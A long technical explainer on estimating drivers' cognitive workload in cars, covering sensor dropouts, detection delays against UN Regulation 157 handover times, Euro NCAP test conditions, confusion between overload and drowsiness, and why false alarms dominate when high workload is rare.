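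On real roads, the seatbelt produced a usable heart-rate signal for 70 to 80% of driving time. Vibration and the driver's movements spoiled the rest. That was good for a prototype in 2019, but it left the car without a heart rate for about six to nine minutes of every half hour.

### Movement, speech and temperature

Movement also affects other contact sensors. An optical pulse sensor, the kind in a watch, shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. When the wrist twists, the sensor shifts against the skin, and the amount of returning light changes for reasons unrelated to blood. Wang, Cai and colleagues first tried a fingertip sensor as the reference for their cameras, but gave it up because turning the steering wheel corrupted the signal. Movement disturbs skin conductance readings too. In one road study that Sriranga and colleagues reviewed, the driver's posture and the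 car's vibration affected heart-rate variability, and the results did not match the drivers' own ratings.

Speech changes the body as well as the measurement. It alters breathing, which also shifts the timing of heartbeats, so even a perfect sensor would record a change. Sriranga and colleagues found that breathing rate had little or no significant relation to workload in most studies, which they attribute to speech and other outside influences.

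Temperature can distort pulse and skin conductance readings. Cold narrows the blood vessels in the hands, which weakens an optical pulse signal. A hot cabin makes the driver sweat, which raises skin conductance even if workload hasn't risen.

Wristbands also aren't part of the car, so a manufacturer can't count on the driver wearing one, charging it or fastening it equally tightly every day. A driver's own watch might usefully add to the other data, but no safety function should depend on it.

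Headsets that record brain activity are even less suitable. The sensors need good contact and careful placement, and few people would wear a headset for a routine trip. They do work as research tools. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded brain and muscle activity from 48 people in a simulator to study how they reacted to automation failures.

### When the car does the steering

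Vehicle data avoids all these problems with skin, light and comfort, and the car already collects it. It worked fairly well in Jaguar Land Rover's road study, but the drivers in that study steered and braked themselves. Once the car takes over, the steering angle and pedal signals reflect its controller's actions rather than the driver's.

A classifier that kept using lane-position measures while lane-centring was on might do worse than chance. Lane position varied less under load in Joyson's simulator, as it did in the calm-road experiments. If the lane-centring system holds the car more steadily than the driver would, a model trained on manual driving could classify workload as high for as long as the system is on.

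Wheel electrodes also stop working under automation, because the driver lets go of the wheel. Of the three measures in Joyson's model, only heart rate would still be usable. Lane position would reflect the automated controller instead of the driver, and the seatbelt can't measure beat-to-beat variability. Ripper and colleagues developed the seatbelt partly because they foresaw the problem of drivers letting go of the wheel. Cameras and radar also work with hands off the wheel, though the camera may lose sight of a Level 3 driver's eyes if the driver bends over a book.

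So the cheapest and most natural sensors for manual driving are no longer useful at Level 3, where the argument for estimating workload is strongest. A manufacturer would need a separate model for automated driving, trained on data from people who were being driven. That model could still use speed, traffic and road type to measure how demanding the situation is, but not to measure the driver's behaviour. The manufacturer would also have to allow for the period just after a handover, when the data window still contains the controller's steering.

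### Euro NCAP's list of difficult drivers

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has published a list of people and conditions that driver monitoring systems should cope with. The list is meant for gaze, drowsiness and similar checks, not workload, but it would make a good minimum test for any classifier that relies on a camera.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (July 2026 version) sets two standards. "Functional" means the system has to work in a given condition. "Inform if not functional" lets the system fail as long as the car notifies the driver, visually or audibly, within ten seconds.

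| | Functional | Inform if not functional |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | From 16–18 to 80 years old; male and female; small women to large men; all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale; eyelid openings of 6 to 12 mm | – |
| Lighting | From night (1 lux) to bright day (100,000 lux) | – |
| Eyewear | Clear lenses that pass over 70% of light, including thick rims | Sunglasses that pass under 15% |
| Face and head | Short and long facial hair; face masks | Hats and caps; a fringe over the eyes; thick eyelash make-up |
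| Hands | – | One hand at the top of the wheel |
| Behaviour | Talking | – |

The manufacturer doesn't have to meet a pass mark for eating, laughing, singing, smoking, rubbing the eyes or sneezing, and only has to describe whether and how they affect the system. The percentages for sunglasses refer to the light the camera uses, so two pairs that look equally dark to a person may be very different for an infrared camera.

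A system that meets the list for gaze may still fail it for workload. A face mask leaves the eyes visible but covers much of the skin that a camera uses to measure pulse. Talking barely hides the eyes either, but in PhysDrive it made every pulse method less accurate. A manufacturer should repeat the list's tests for each signal its classifier uses, with drivers under both low and high workload. It would also need to add conditions for sensors other than cameras, such as thick coats for a seatbelt sensor. Euro NCAP's rules for touch controls mention cold, dry, calloused and wet fingers and non-conductive gloves, all of which would be worth testing on steering wheel electrodes.

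The duty to inform the driver also has a gap that matters for estimating workload. Euro NCAP calls a system "degraded" if it loses one part, such as eye tracking, and "non-functional" only if all of it becomes unavailable. Read literally, the ten-second rule applies only to non-functional systems. A driver in dark sunglasses might get no notice if the camera could still follow the head, even though a classifier that depended on the pupils would have lost its main input.

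Manufacturers support most of their claims with a dossier, and laboratories then make spot checks. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver wears a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, pair of sunglasses or face mask, and in a separate test uses one hand to block a camera behind the wheel for at least ten seconds. The track tests take place without rain or strong shadows, and the car never drives towards or away from direct sun. These limits make the results repeatable but exclude the flickering shade and low sun that caused Wang, Cai and colleagues so much trouble. The tester also drives each car on public roads and notes false warnings, but a manufacturer would have to test a workload classifier in difficult light much more systematically than that.

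### When a signal disappears

Some sensor will drop out on most trips, so the classifier needs a rule for missing data. The worst rule is to fill in a default value such as zero, because in z-scores zero stands for the driver's own average without a task. When the woman from the earlier examples squints into the sun at a busy junction, the camera may lose her pupils. If the software then enters a zero, the model receives the data of a relaxed driver, and its workload estimate could fall while she is dealing with the junction.

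A better design starts with a quality score for every signal. For pulse, a common choice is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

quality = 10 × log₁₀(power at the heart rate and its first harmonic / power at other frequencies)

Wang, Cai and colleagues measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of −5.12 decibels with automatic exposure and −0.82 with their own method, so on average there was more noise than signal with both. They knew the true heart rate from chest electrodes, but a car would have to use its own estimate. A row of evenly spaced trees might produce a strong, regular flicker that looks like a clean pulse. The car should therefore also use independent evidence, such as an accelerometer to detect rough road and a check on whether the seatbelt and the camera give the same heart rate.

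The car must then choose a model that needs only the signals that are still good. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest switching between sensors according to conditions, since rough roads affect radar most and changing light affects cameras. Four data sources give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations. A manufacturer could train a fallback model for each, or train a single model with sensors randomly blanked out so that it learns to work without them.

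Either way, the manufacturer has to test every combination on new drivers and set a separate threshold for each combination. Suppose the full model puts the woman's probability of high workload at 0.62. She puts on sunglasses, and the fallback model, which uses only heart rate and road type, gives 0.48 for the same state. With a single threshold of 0.5, the system would stop classifying her workload as high, although it hadn't changed.

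Fallback models also keep the system available for longer. If a classifier needs three sensors that each work 80% of the time and fail independently, all three will work together only 51% of the time (0.8³). In practice, sensors often fail together. A sharp turn can twist the wrist, hide part of the face and take a hand off the wheel electrodes at once. Gaps in the data are therefore likely to cluster at junctions and roundabouts, where workload tends to be high. A study that discards incomplete windows before calculating accuracy may be leaving out the moments that matter most, so a manufacturer should report the share of driving time with a usable estimate alongside the accuracy.

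If there is too little good data even for a fallback model, the output should be "unknown". This differs from a probability of 0.5, which can result from plenty of good but conflicting data. The decision to output "unknown" has to depend on signal quality as well as the model's confidence, because the n-back models in REVELIO gave badly wrong probabilities when tested on driving. While the estimate is "unknown", the car should behave as if it had no workload classifier, with its standard warnings and handover time. It should never treat "unknown" as "low", because a driver whose eyes, pulse and hands are all out of the sensors' range may be turning round to deal with a child in the back seat.

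## How long after workload rises can the car respond?

A workload estimate describes the driver over the past several seconds or minutes, even when every sensor is working. The car's computer can run a classifier in milliseconds, but it needs much longer to collect evidence that workload has risen. If the estimate uses the last 30 seconds of data, the car might respond more than 20 seconds after the rise, by which time a short burst of workload may be over.

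### Where the time goes

The driver's body takes a moment to react to extra load. The window then has to fill with enough data from after the change, the computer has to calculate an estimate, and the software usually waits for further estimates to confirm the first. If the car responds with a warning, the driver also needs time to notice it and act. These delays add up:

delay = b + fL + w + (k − 1)s + c + r

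Here b is the body's response time and L is the length of the window. The classifier's output switches once a fraction f of the window comes from after the change. The car makes a new estimate every s seconds, so it waits another w seconds (between 0 and s) for the next one, and k estimates in a row must agree. Computing takes c, and the driver's reaction takes r, which is zero if the car only holds back a message.

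Suppose a woman is driving at 120 km/h when her brother calls, and her workload jumps at once. The car's classifier averages her signals over 30 seconds, and its threshold is halfway between the usual low and high values, so the average takes 15 seconds to reach it. The car makes an estimate every 3 seconds, so the first "high" estimate comes after 15 to 18 seconds. If the car waits for three "high" estimates in a row, it responds after 21 to 24 seconds, by which time it has travelled 700 to 800 metres. A computing time of 50 milliseconds adds less than 2 metres. The example leaves out the time her body takes to respond and her own reaction time, which could add several seconds.

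The car takes longer to respond to drivers whose signals rise less. If a driver's signals rise only 60% as far as usual, the average takes 25 seconds to reach the same threshold, and the car responds after 31 to 34 seconds. If they rise less than half as far as usual, the car never responds.

Short bursts of workload cause a different problem because they can end before the car responds. Suppose a merge takes up nearly all of a driver's capacity for 20 seconds, and then the road is quiet. The 30-second average passes the midpoint at 15 seconds and stays above it until 35 seconds. If the car needs three matching estimates to switch in either direction, it labels workload "high" from about 21–24 seconds until about 41–44 seconds. It would therefore deliver a text message during the merge and hold one back afterwards. A burst shorter than 15 seconds would never raise the average to the midpoint.

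### How long each signal needs

The body's response times below are rough textbook values, and the window lengths are typical of published studies.

| Signal | Time before the body responds | Data used for one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | Under 1 second | 2 to 10 seconds |
| Pupil size | Under 1 second, with a peak 1 to 2 seconds after the load begins | 10 to 30 seconds |
| Gaze spread | About 1 second | 15 to 60 seconds |
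| Skin conductance | 1 to 3 seconds, then a few more to peak | 10 to 60 seconds |
| Heart rate | A few seconds | 10 to 60 seconds |
| Breathing | One or two breaths | 30 seconds or more |
| Heart-rate variability | Several seconds | Usually 5 minutes, sometimes 1 |

For most signals, the body responds well before the car has collected a full window of data. Pupils widen within a second, but they also widen and narrow for other reasons, so researchers average pupil size over a longer period. *Cognitive Distraction Detection Using Gaze and Pupil with an Interpretable Approach*, by Tamura, Stent and colleagues, used 20-second samples from 52 simulator drivers at the Toyota Research Institute.

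Heart-rate variability is the slowest measure to respond. It measures how much the gaps between heartbeats vary, and some of that variation comes in waves lasting 10 seconds or more, so a brief recording captures only a few. In *Ultra-short term HRV features as surrogates of short term HRV*, Castaldo, Montesinos and colleagues treat five minutes as the nominal length of a short recording. After a sudden change, a five-minute average would take two and a half minutes to move halfway to its new level, and a car at 120 km/h would travel 5 kilometres in that time.

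Shorter recordings are possible, but they can give different values. *Analysis of heart rate and heart rate variability for stress evaluation* (2022) compared one-minute and five-minute recordings. Most measures correlated strongly between the two lengths, but only the average heart rate and the average gap between beats also agreed closely in value. A measure can correlate well and still be consistently higher or lower in the shorter recording, so a threshold based on five-minute data would be wrong for one-minute data. A manufacturer could retrain its classifier on one-minute recordings, but it would have to show that the shorter measure still tracked workload.

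### Computing in the car

Computing adds little to the delay, even on cheap hardware, as *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (Ahsani and Khalaj, 2025) shows. The paper describes a camera system that recognises 17 behaviours, such as texting, reaching behind and yawning, but doesn't estimate workload.

Their network has about 15.8 million adjustable weights. To run it on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer, they used quantisation, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of the usual 32. This cut the space the weights take up from 63 megabytes to about 16. In a moving car, the system processed about 16 frames a second and took less than 60 milliseconds for each.

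Ahsani and Khalaj found single-frame predictions too noisy to act on. By default, their system gives an alert only when the probability of a behaviour stays at 0.75 or more for about a second. At 120 km/h, the car travels 2 metres while the computer processes one frame and 33 metres during the wait, so a processor twice as fast would save only about a metre.

Running the model in the car also avoids the delay of sending data to a remote server, and it works where there is no signal. Some research models are not ready to run in a car. *Physiologically Grounded Driver Behavior Classification* (2026) uses 2-second windows of drivers' body signals, but leaves quantisation and pruning (removing weights that contribute little) to future work.

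### Half-second windows

Some classifiers use very short windows of data. For *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Driver Cognitive Distraction Detection*, Fresta, Bellotti and colleagues (2025) recorded 42 people in a driving simulator as they did a task based on the game Twenty Questions. The researchers fed the raw signals, sampled 60 times a second, into deep networks designed for time series. The networks could classify windows as short as 0.5 seconds, or 30 readings per signal.

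Vehicle data was essential to this performance, while body signals were useful but contributed less. The researchers also compared how models performed on people in the training data and on new people. Eye-tracking data and especially body signals varied a lot between people, so models that relied on them overfitted to the people in the training data. The deep networks carried over to new people better than simpler models did and coped better with sensor failures. Fresta and colleagues still concluded that a commercial system would need fine-tuning on data from its actual driver.

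One study measured the size, computing time and energy use of its workload models on two embedded platforms and found it feasible to run them in a car, so computing is unlikely to be an obstacle. The models' dependence on vehicle data is a bigger concern, because that data no longer reflects the driver once the car steers itself.

Classifying a half-second window correctly is also different from detecting a rise in workload within half a second. In an experiment with long task periods, most windows come from well after the task began, when the driver's pupils are already wide, their heart rate has risen, and they have settled into a way of driving. A half-second sample can reveal this state even if the state took 10 seconds to develop.

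A delay in detecting high workload barely lowers a classifier's average accuracy. Suppose a high-workload task lasts three minutes, or 360 half-second windows, and the classifier wrongly labels the first 10 seconds "low" but gets the rest right. It makes 20 errors and is still 94% accurate, but a car using it would respond at least 10 seconds late every time.

The same problem affects *EveLoad* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which filmed the eyes of 20 people at a desk with an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. Its classifier distinguished six levels of load from very brief samples with about 96% accuracy. But each level was a sequence of 200 items lasting two and a half or five minutes, and the training and test data came from the same sequences, so the result doesn't show how quickly the classifier would detect a change from one level to another.

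To measure this delay, researchers would have to run a classifier continuously through many known changes in workload and record how long it took to respond to each. They should report the slowest responses as well as the average, and count the changes it missed. Otherwise a classifier could seem fast because it detected only the obvious changes. They would also need to count false alarms, because a classifier that always output "high" would show no delay when workload rose.

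Real-world data may call for longer windows too. Fresta, Bellotti and colleagues sorted drivers' attention into three classes in *On-Board Deployability of a Deep Learning-Based System for Distraction and Inattention Detection*. They found that a 5-second window gave the best trade-off between delay and the information needed to detect distraction. Their models ran in real time on three embedded platforms, including a mainstream, low-cost microcontroller. If such a system made an estimate every second and needed three estimates to agree, it would respond after about 4.5 to 5.5 seconds, not counting the time the body takes to respond. That is much faster than the 21 to 24 seconds in the earlier example. However, distraction often shows in the eyes and hands, and a 5-second window may not be enough to detect workload.

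### What a shorter window costs

Shorter windows usually make more errors because they contain less evidence. *Heatmap-Based Method for Estimating Drivers' Cognitive Distraction* (2020) measured this on drivers who were not in the training data. The method turns each window of gaze data into a map of where the driver looked, then classifies the driver as distracted or not. The last two columns below show how long a simple average would take to reach the midpoint and how far the car would travel in that time at 120 km/h.

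| Window | Accuracy on new drivers | Time to midpoint | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 62.6% | 2.5 seconds | 83 m |
| 15 seconds | 70.8% | 7.5 seconds | 250 m |
| 30 seconds | 81.4% | 15 seconds | 500 m |
| 40 seconds | 84.7% | 20 seconds | 667 m |
| 60 seconds | 85.3% | 30 seconds | 1,000 m |

Lengthening the window from 5 to 30 seconds raises accuracy by almost 19 points. Going from 40 to 60 seconds raises it by less than one point and adds 10 seconds of delay, which isn't worthwhile in a car. Even the 30-second version missed 26.5% of the windows in which the driver was distracted.

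The best window length depends on the purpose. *EyeBrain* (2026), which classified mental activity from pupils and fixations, got its best results with 90-second windows. Its tasks lasted seven and a half minutes, so most windows fell entirely within one task. On a road where workload changes every 20 seconds, a 90-second window would mix several states. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025), which adapted a virtual-reality training game to its player in real time, used 15-second windows within 60-second levels.

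Recording brain activity for a few more seconds doesn't always make workload estimates more accurate. *Filter Bank Common Spatial Patterns in Mental Workload Estimation* (2015) compared recordings of 2, 4 and 6 seconds. Longer recordings significantly improved accuracy on a spatial memory task but not on a verbal one. They were also more likely to contain a blink or a muscle movement, so the researchers discarded more of them and had fewer left for training.

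Requiring several estimates in a row to agree reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. The 30-second gaze classifier wrongly flagged 10.5% of undistracted windows, so three independent errors in a row would occur only about 0.1% of the time (0.105³). But with a new estimate every 3 seconds, neighbouring windows share 90% of their data, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next. Waiting for two more estimates delays the car's response by 6 seconds, and those estimates are based largely on the same data as the first.

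A better rule would wait less when the evidence is stronger. Jaguar Land Rover's Bayesian filter can do this, because stronger evidence moves its estimated probability of high workload further. Suppose the probability starts at 0.30, the car acts at 0.75 and, for simplicity, the filter treats workload as constant between updates. If each new set of signals is twice as common under high workload as under low, the probability rises to 0.46, then 0.63, then 0.77, so the car acts after three updates. If the signals are ten times as common, one update raises it to 0.81. But an unusual movement, such as swerving round a pothole, may look like strong evidence and cause an immediate false alarm.

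### The ten-second handover

A 20-second delay is too long for many handovers from automated driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads.

When the car issues a takeover request, it must keep driving while it waits for the driver. It has to escalate the request within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but may start immediately if the vehicle or the automated system has a severe failure.

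In the earlier example, the classifier needed 21 to 24 seconds to detect a jump in workload. If the takeover request itself overloads the driver, the classifier would not detect it until well after the ten seconds had passed. The estimate available when the request begins describes the driver's earlier state, which may no longer apply. Under the United Nations rules, a film on the car's own screen must stop as soon as the request begins, and much of the data in the classifier's window would then come from a task that has just ended.

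The estimate is more useful when the handover is known in advance. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At a steady 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres in the ten seconds before it brakes. It then needs another 139 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, normally the maximum deceleration intended under the rules, so the request must come at least 472 metres before the event. A car that has been monitoring the driver for several minutes could easily issue the request earlier if the driver is under sustained load.

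For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, so a workload estimate can't bring the request forward. But ten seconds is a minimum, so the car could give a driver with a high workload longer before it begins to stop, provided it could still drive safely.

The regulation allows more time for checking whether the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it must warn the driver immediately and issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. A driver who became unresponsive just after giving those signs might not get a request for 45 seconds. A 30-second workload window would fit within this limit, but a driver can be awake, blinking and still too busy to take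 over promptly.

### Which responses can wait

Collision warnings leave even less time than handovers. Suppose two cars are travelling at 120 km/h with a two-second gap, and the one in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the following driver does nothing, the cars collide after about 4.7 seconds. The warning system could use an existing estimate to decide how early to alert someone who has been on the phone for five minutes, but it would not have time to wait for a new estimate of whether the braking car had overloaded the driver.

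| Response | Time available | Would a delay of 21 to 24 seconds matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back optional messages | Often minutes | Little during a long call, but it would miss a short merge |
| Keep a longer following distance | Tens of seconds | Little if the load lasts |
| Request a planned handover earlier | Often minutes | Little if the load began well beforehand |
| Allow longer for an unplanned handover | About 10 seconds | Yes, unless the load began well beforehand |
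| Give a collision warning earlier | A few seconds | Yes, unless the load began well beforehand |
| Take control because workload has just risen | A few seconds or less | Yes, the car would act too late |

The car also takes time to respond. To lengthen the gap from 1.5 to 2 seconds at 120 km/h, it has to drop back about 17 metres. This would take about 12 seconds if it drove 5 km/h slower than the car in front, so the full gap would be in place 33 to 36 seconds after workload rose. That could still help during a ten-minute phone call, but it would be too late for a 20-second merge.

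For short bursts of high workload, the car would do better to use information it has immediately. It can detect when the driver switches on the indicator, turns the wheel sharply or answers a call through the car, and a map can show a junction before the driver reaches it. None of these measures workload, but the car could hold back a text as soon as the indicator came on, then use the slower workload estimate to decide when to deliver it.

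## What happens when the car misjudges the driver's state?

If a car holds back a text because the indicator is on, and the driver turns out not to be busy, the mistake does almost no harm. Mistakes matter more when the car sounds an alarm or takes over part of the driving, because a response that helps an overloaded driver can harm a drowsy one, and vice versa.

### Right and wrong responses

A hypothetical car sorts drivers into three states and has one response for each. When it estimates that the driver is overloaded, it silences messages and takes over steering and speed. When it estimates a normal load, it does nothing. When it estimates that the driver is drowsy, it sounds a loud alarm and suggests a break.

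| True state | Car estimates overload and takes over | Car estimates normal load and does nothing | Car estimates drowsiness and sounds the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | The driver gets relief | The driver gets no relief, and messages keep coming | The alarm adds to the load |
| Normal load | The driver loses control of the car for no reason | Nothing changes | The driver hears a needless alarm |
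| Drowsiness | The driver has even less to do and may fall asleep sooner | The driver gets no warning | The alarm may rouse the driver |

When the car wrongly judges the driver's load to be normal, the driver is roughly as well off as in a car without the system. Confusing overload with drowsiness is worse, because the car then does the opposite of what the driver needs. If the woman driving home is merging in heavy rain and the car sounds a drowsiness alarm, she has to work out what it means just as she needs to check her mirrors. If the car later mistakes her drowsiness on the empty motorway for overload and takes over the steering, it removes the little work that was keeping her awake.

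In *Driver State Classification*, Ayas, He and Donmez (2025) warn of the risks of alerting an overloaded driver and of giving a drowsy driver less to do, citing aviation research for the first and a paper on fatigue for the second. There is little direct evidence from cars. They count more than 700 studies in the past decade on developing driver monitoring systems, but only 20 that evaluated what such systems do about drowsiness.

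### Busy drivers labelled as drowsy

Most studies train a model to tell one bad state from normal driving, so they can't show how often it would confuse two bad states. Ayas and colleagues trained a single model to distinguish high load, alertness and drowsiness. They recruited 35 people for a simulator study at the University of Toronto and could analyse data from 27. These 14 women and 13 men had an average age of 36.7. Every session began at 2 pm, after the drivers had gone five hours without caffeine.

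The drivers followed a quiet rural highway with a 60 mph limit. During the first ten minutes they did the 1-back and 2-back memory tasks for about two minutes each, counting the matches in each series of ten letters and then saying the total aloud. They then drove without a task until they showed signs of falling asleep, for up to an hour and a half in total. Two trained raters later watched the video and rated drowsiness for each minute, counting eyelid closures of one to two seconds, for example, as a sign of moderate drowsiness.

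The researchers recorded speed, lane position, steering, heart activity and skin conductance. They also tracked the drivers' eyes but dropped that data because it was unreliable, especially when drivers were drowsy. Some of the remaining signals distinguished load from drowsiness well. Drivers held their lane more steadily under load and less steadily when drowsy, and their hearts beat faster under load. But speed varied more and skin conductance was higher in both the 2-back and the very drowsy state than in the alert state.

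For the classifiers, the researchers left out five drivers with noisy heart data and all the "slightly drowsy" periods. This left 1,787 windows of 30 seconds. The driver was under high load in 185 of them, alert in 369 and moderately or very drowsy in 1,233. The researchers trained five kinds of model, including a random forest and a support-vector machine. The best models had an area under the curve of 85% for detecting high load and 79% for drowsiness, and average accuracy reached 76%.

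The confusion matrices, however, show that each of the five models labelled between 33 and 46 of the 68 high-load test windows as drowsy. A car that acted on these labels would have sounded its wake-up alarm in about half to two-thirds of the windows in which the driver was busiest.

The main cause was probably imbalanced training data. Because 69% of the windows were drowsy, predicting "drowsy" in uncertain cases would usually be correct. The researchers tried three ways to balance the classes. Up-sampling repeats windows from the rarer classes, SMOTE creates artificial ones by blending similar windows, and down-sampling removes windows from the more common classes. The ranges below cover all five models.

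| Resampling | High load labelled drowsy (of 68) | High load labelled correctly (of 68) | Drowsy labelled high load (of 414) | Drowsy labelled correctly (of 414) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33–46 | 13–29 | 7–15 | 367–397 |
| Up-sampling | 10–62 | 6–41 | 0–56 | 214–400 |
| SMOTE | 10–62 | 6–47 | 0–77 | 240–402 |
| Down-sampling | 9–17 | 35–48 | 56–91 | 212–262 |

Only down-sampling reduced how often every model labelled high load as drowsiness, and it made the opposite error much more common. The models then labelled between 14% and 22% of drowsy windows as high load, so a car that relieves overloaded drivers would have relieved these drowsy ones too. With up-sampling or SMOTE, the support-vector machine labelled 62 of the 68 high-load windows as drowsy, more than before.

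An engineer relying on overall accuracy would have made the wrong choice. Calculated from the matrices, overall accuracy was 71 to 74% without resampling and 57 to 63% with down-sampling. A model that always predicted "drowsy" would have scored 68%.

*Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) cites a large naturalistic study that found visible drowsiness in less than 2% of ordinary driving segments. A model trained on data in which drivers were drowsy more than two-thirds of the time would need correcting before being used in a car.

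The results would probably be even worse for new drivers, because the researchers split the windows at random, putting the same people in both the training and test data. They also standardised each driver's signals using that driver's busy, alert and drowsy windows, which a new car wouldn't have. Drift over the hour could also have helped the models, since the memory tasks always came early and most of the drowsiness came late.

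The number of test windows is also odd. The stated 20% test share of 1,787 windows would be 357, but each matrix contains 610, or 34%. Adding back the excluded drivers doesn't explain this. If the 68 high-load test windows were a fifth of all high-load windows, there would be 340 in total, but 27 drivers doing four minutes of tasks each would supply only about 216. Ayas and colleagues don't explain the gap. Perhaps they held back a third of the data for testing, which would be harmless. But if the matrices include windows from the training set, the true error rates are higher than these.

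These problems make the study better evidence that the two states can be confused than of how often a production car would confuse them. A car with a working camera could also use eyelid data, which these models did not have.

### Why most "high" verdicts can be wrong

Even a classifier with good sensitivity and specificity can be wrong most of the time when it gives a "high" verdict. The share of these verdicts that are correct, the positive predictive value, also depends on how common high load is:

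positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of windows with truly high load. The numerator is the share of all windows correctly judged "high", and the denominator adds the share wrongly judged "high".

Suppose a car makes 120 separate estimates of driver workload an hour, with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and workload is high in 5% of them. The car would detect about 5 of the 6 cases of high workload, but would also wrongly report high workload in about 17 of the other 114 cases (0.15 × 114). Only about 23% of its roughly 22 reports of high workload an hour would be correct.

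The same classifier looks much better when high load is common:

| Share of windows with high load | True "high" verdicts an hour | False "high" verdicts an hour | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 5% | 5 | 17 | 23% |
| 30% | 31 | 13 | 71% |
| 50% | 51 | 9 | 85% |

Many experiments are close to the bottom row because the drivers spend about half their time on a demanding task. Ordinary driving may be closer to the top. If workload were high 5% of the time, the classifier would need a specificity of about 95.5%, with the same sensitivity, for half of its high-workload classifications to be correct, and 99.5% for 90% of them to be correct.

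An easier improvement might be for the car to use its map to decide how far to trust the same classifier. If load is high in 30% of windows at busy junctions, the 30% row shows that a "high" verdict there is right 71% of the time. This assumes that the classifier works equally well at junctions, where sensors may do worse. The 17 false verdicts would tend to come in consecutive windows, because whatever misleads the model in one window often lasts into the next. A driver might experience them as five or six separate mistakes.

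A small trial with log trucks in British Columbia had a far lower positive predictive value, about 1%. In *Evaluation of Seeing Machines*, Shetty and Kohorst (2019) tested a camera system that detects fatigue from the driver's eyes and warns the driver with a sound and a vibrating seat. It gave 88 fatigue alarms over four weeks. Staff at Seeing Machines, which makes the system, reviewed the recordings and judged that one alarm was for real fatigue. In the other 87 cases, the driver had looked away from the road with open eyes, for instance at the instrument panel.

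Two trucks produced 84 of the 87 false fatigue alarms, so something about those drivers or cabs may have triggered them. The report also covers only seven drivers and dates from early 2019, so the product may have improved since. Still, it shows how a car can detect that something is wrong and give the wrong alarm. Drivers called the system too sensitive, and three of the five who answered the survey found its alerts distracting.

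Those alarms may still have helped, since the drivers really were looking away. Recorded distraction events fell from 312 in the four weeks before the alerts were switched on to 97 afterwards. One driver accounted for much of the drop, which was 38% without that driver. There was no control group.

### When should the car act?

Whether a 23% chance of being right is enough depends on the action the car would take. Let p now be the probability that this driver's load is high at this moment. Let C_FP be the penalty for acting when load isn't high (a false positive) and C_FN the penalty for failing to act when it is (a false negative). Correct decisions are assumed to carry no penalty.

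If the car acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If needlessly delaying a text message does 1 unit of harm, and delivering one at a busy moment does 4, the car should hold the text whenever p is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. A verdict that is right 23% of the time is therefore just good enough to act on. Over the hour in the example, acting on every verdict does 17 units of harm, and ignoring them all does 20.

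A car that suddenly takes over the steering could startle a driver who is coping or start a struggle over the wheel, while most overloaded drivers get through a busy moment without crashing. Suppose a needless takeover does 9 units of harm and leaving an overloaded driver in control does 1. The car should then take over only if the probability of overload is above 90%. Acting on all 22 verdicts would do 153 units of harm, compared with 5 for ignoring them.

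These severity ratings are invented, and manufacturers would dispute them, but the decision to act depends only on their ratio. If 23% of alarms are correct, acting makes sense when a missed case is at least 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when the car is only holding back a text, but hard to believe for a takeover.

The rule works only if p is a well-calibrated probability for ordinary driving. Suppose a model trained on data in which half the windows were high-load gives a window an 85% probability of high load. If only 5% of windows on the road are high-load, the same evidence implies a probability of 23%. A car that ignored this difference could treat the window as passing an 80% threshold when the driver's load was probably not high.

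When a driver could be overloaded, normally loaded or drowsy, the car needs more than a correct probability of overload to decide whether to act. Suppose that relieving an overloaded driver prevents 4 units of harm, while relieving a normally loaded driver causes 1 unit and relieving a drowsy driver causes 20. If the car estimates an 80% probability of overload, the expected benefit of acting is 0.8 × 4, or 3.2. If the remaining 20% is all normal load, the expected harm is 0.2, and the car should act. If the remaining 20% is all drowsiness, the expected harm is 4, and it shouldn't. A classifier that outputs only "high" and "not high" can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to train one model on all three states, as Ayas and colleagues did.

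### Annoyance and the off switch

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes how designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. Most alarms are then false, so people trust them less and respond to later ones more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

Driving experiments have had mixed results on whether drivers comply less with less reliable warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people ignored sound cues about road hazards once the errors included false alarms, whether or not the cues were highly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found lower compliance with less reliable warnings. Others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates, and one found an advantage to a poor system, because drivers who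 had learned to ignore it were less affected when it missed something.

Evidence from cars on the road comes mostly from surveys of owners whose cars monitor their gaze and eyelids. In September 2024, Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 American owners of Subarus with DriverFocus, a camera system that warns of distraction and drowsiness. Among the 1,163 who had recently had a drowsiness warning, 81% said they had received one when they weren't drowsy, and only 12% said they had received one when they were about to fall asleep.

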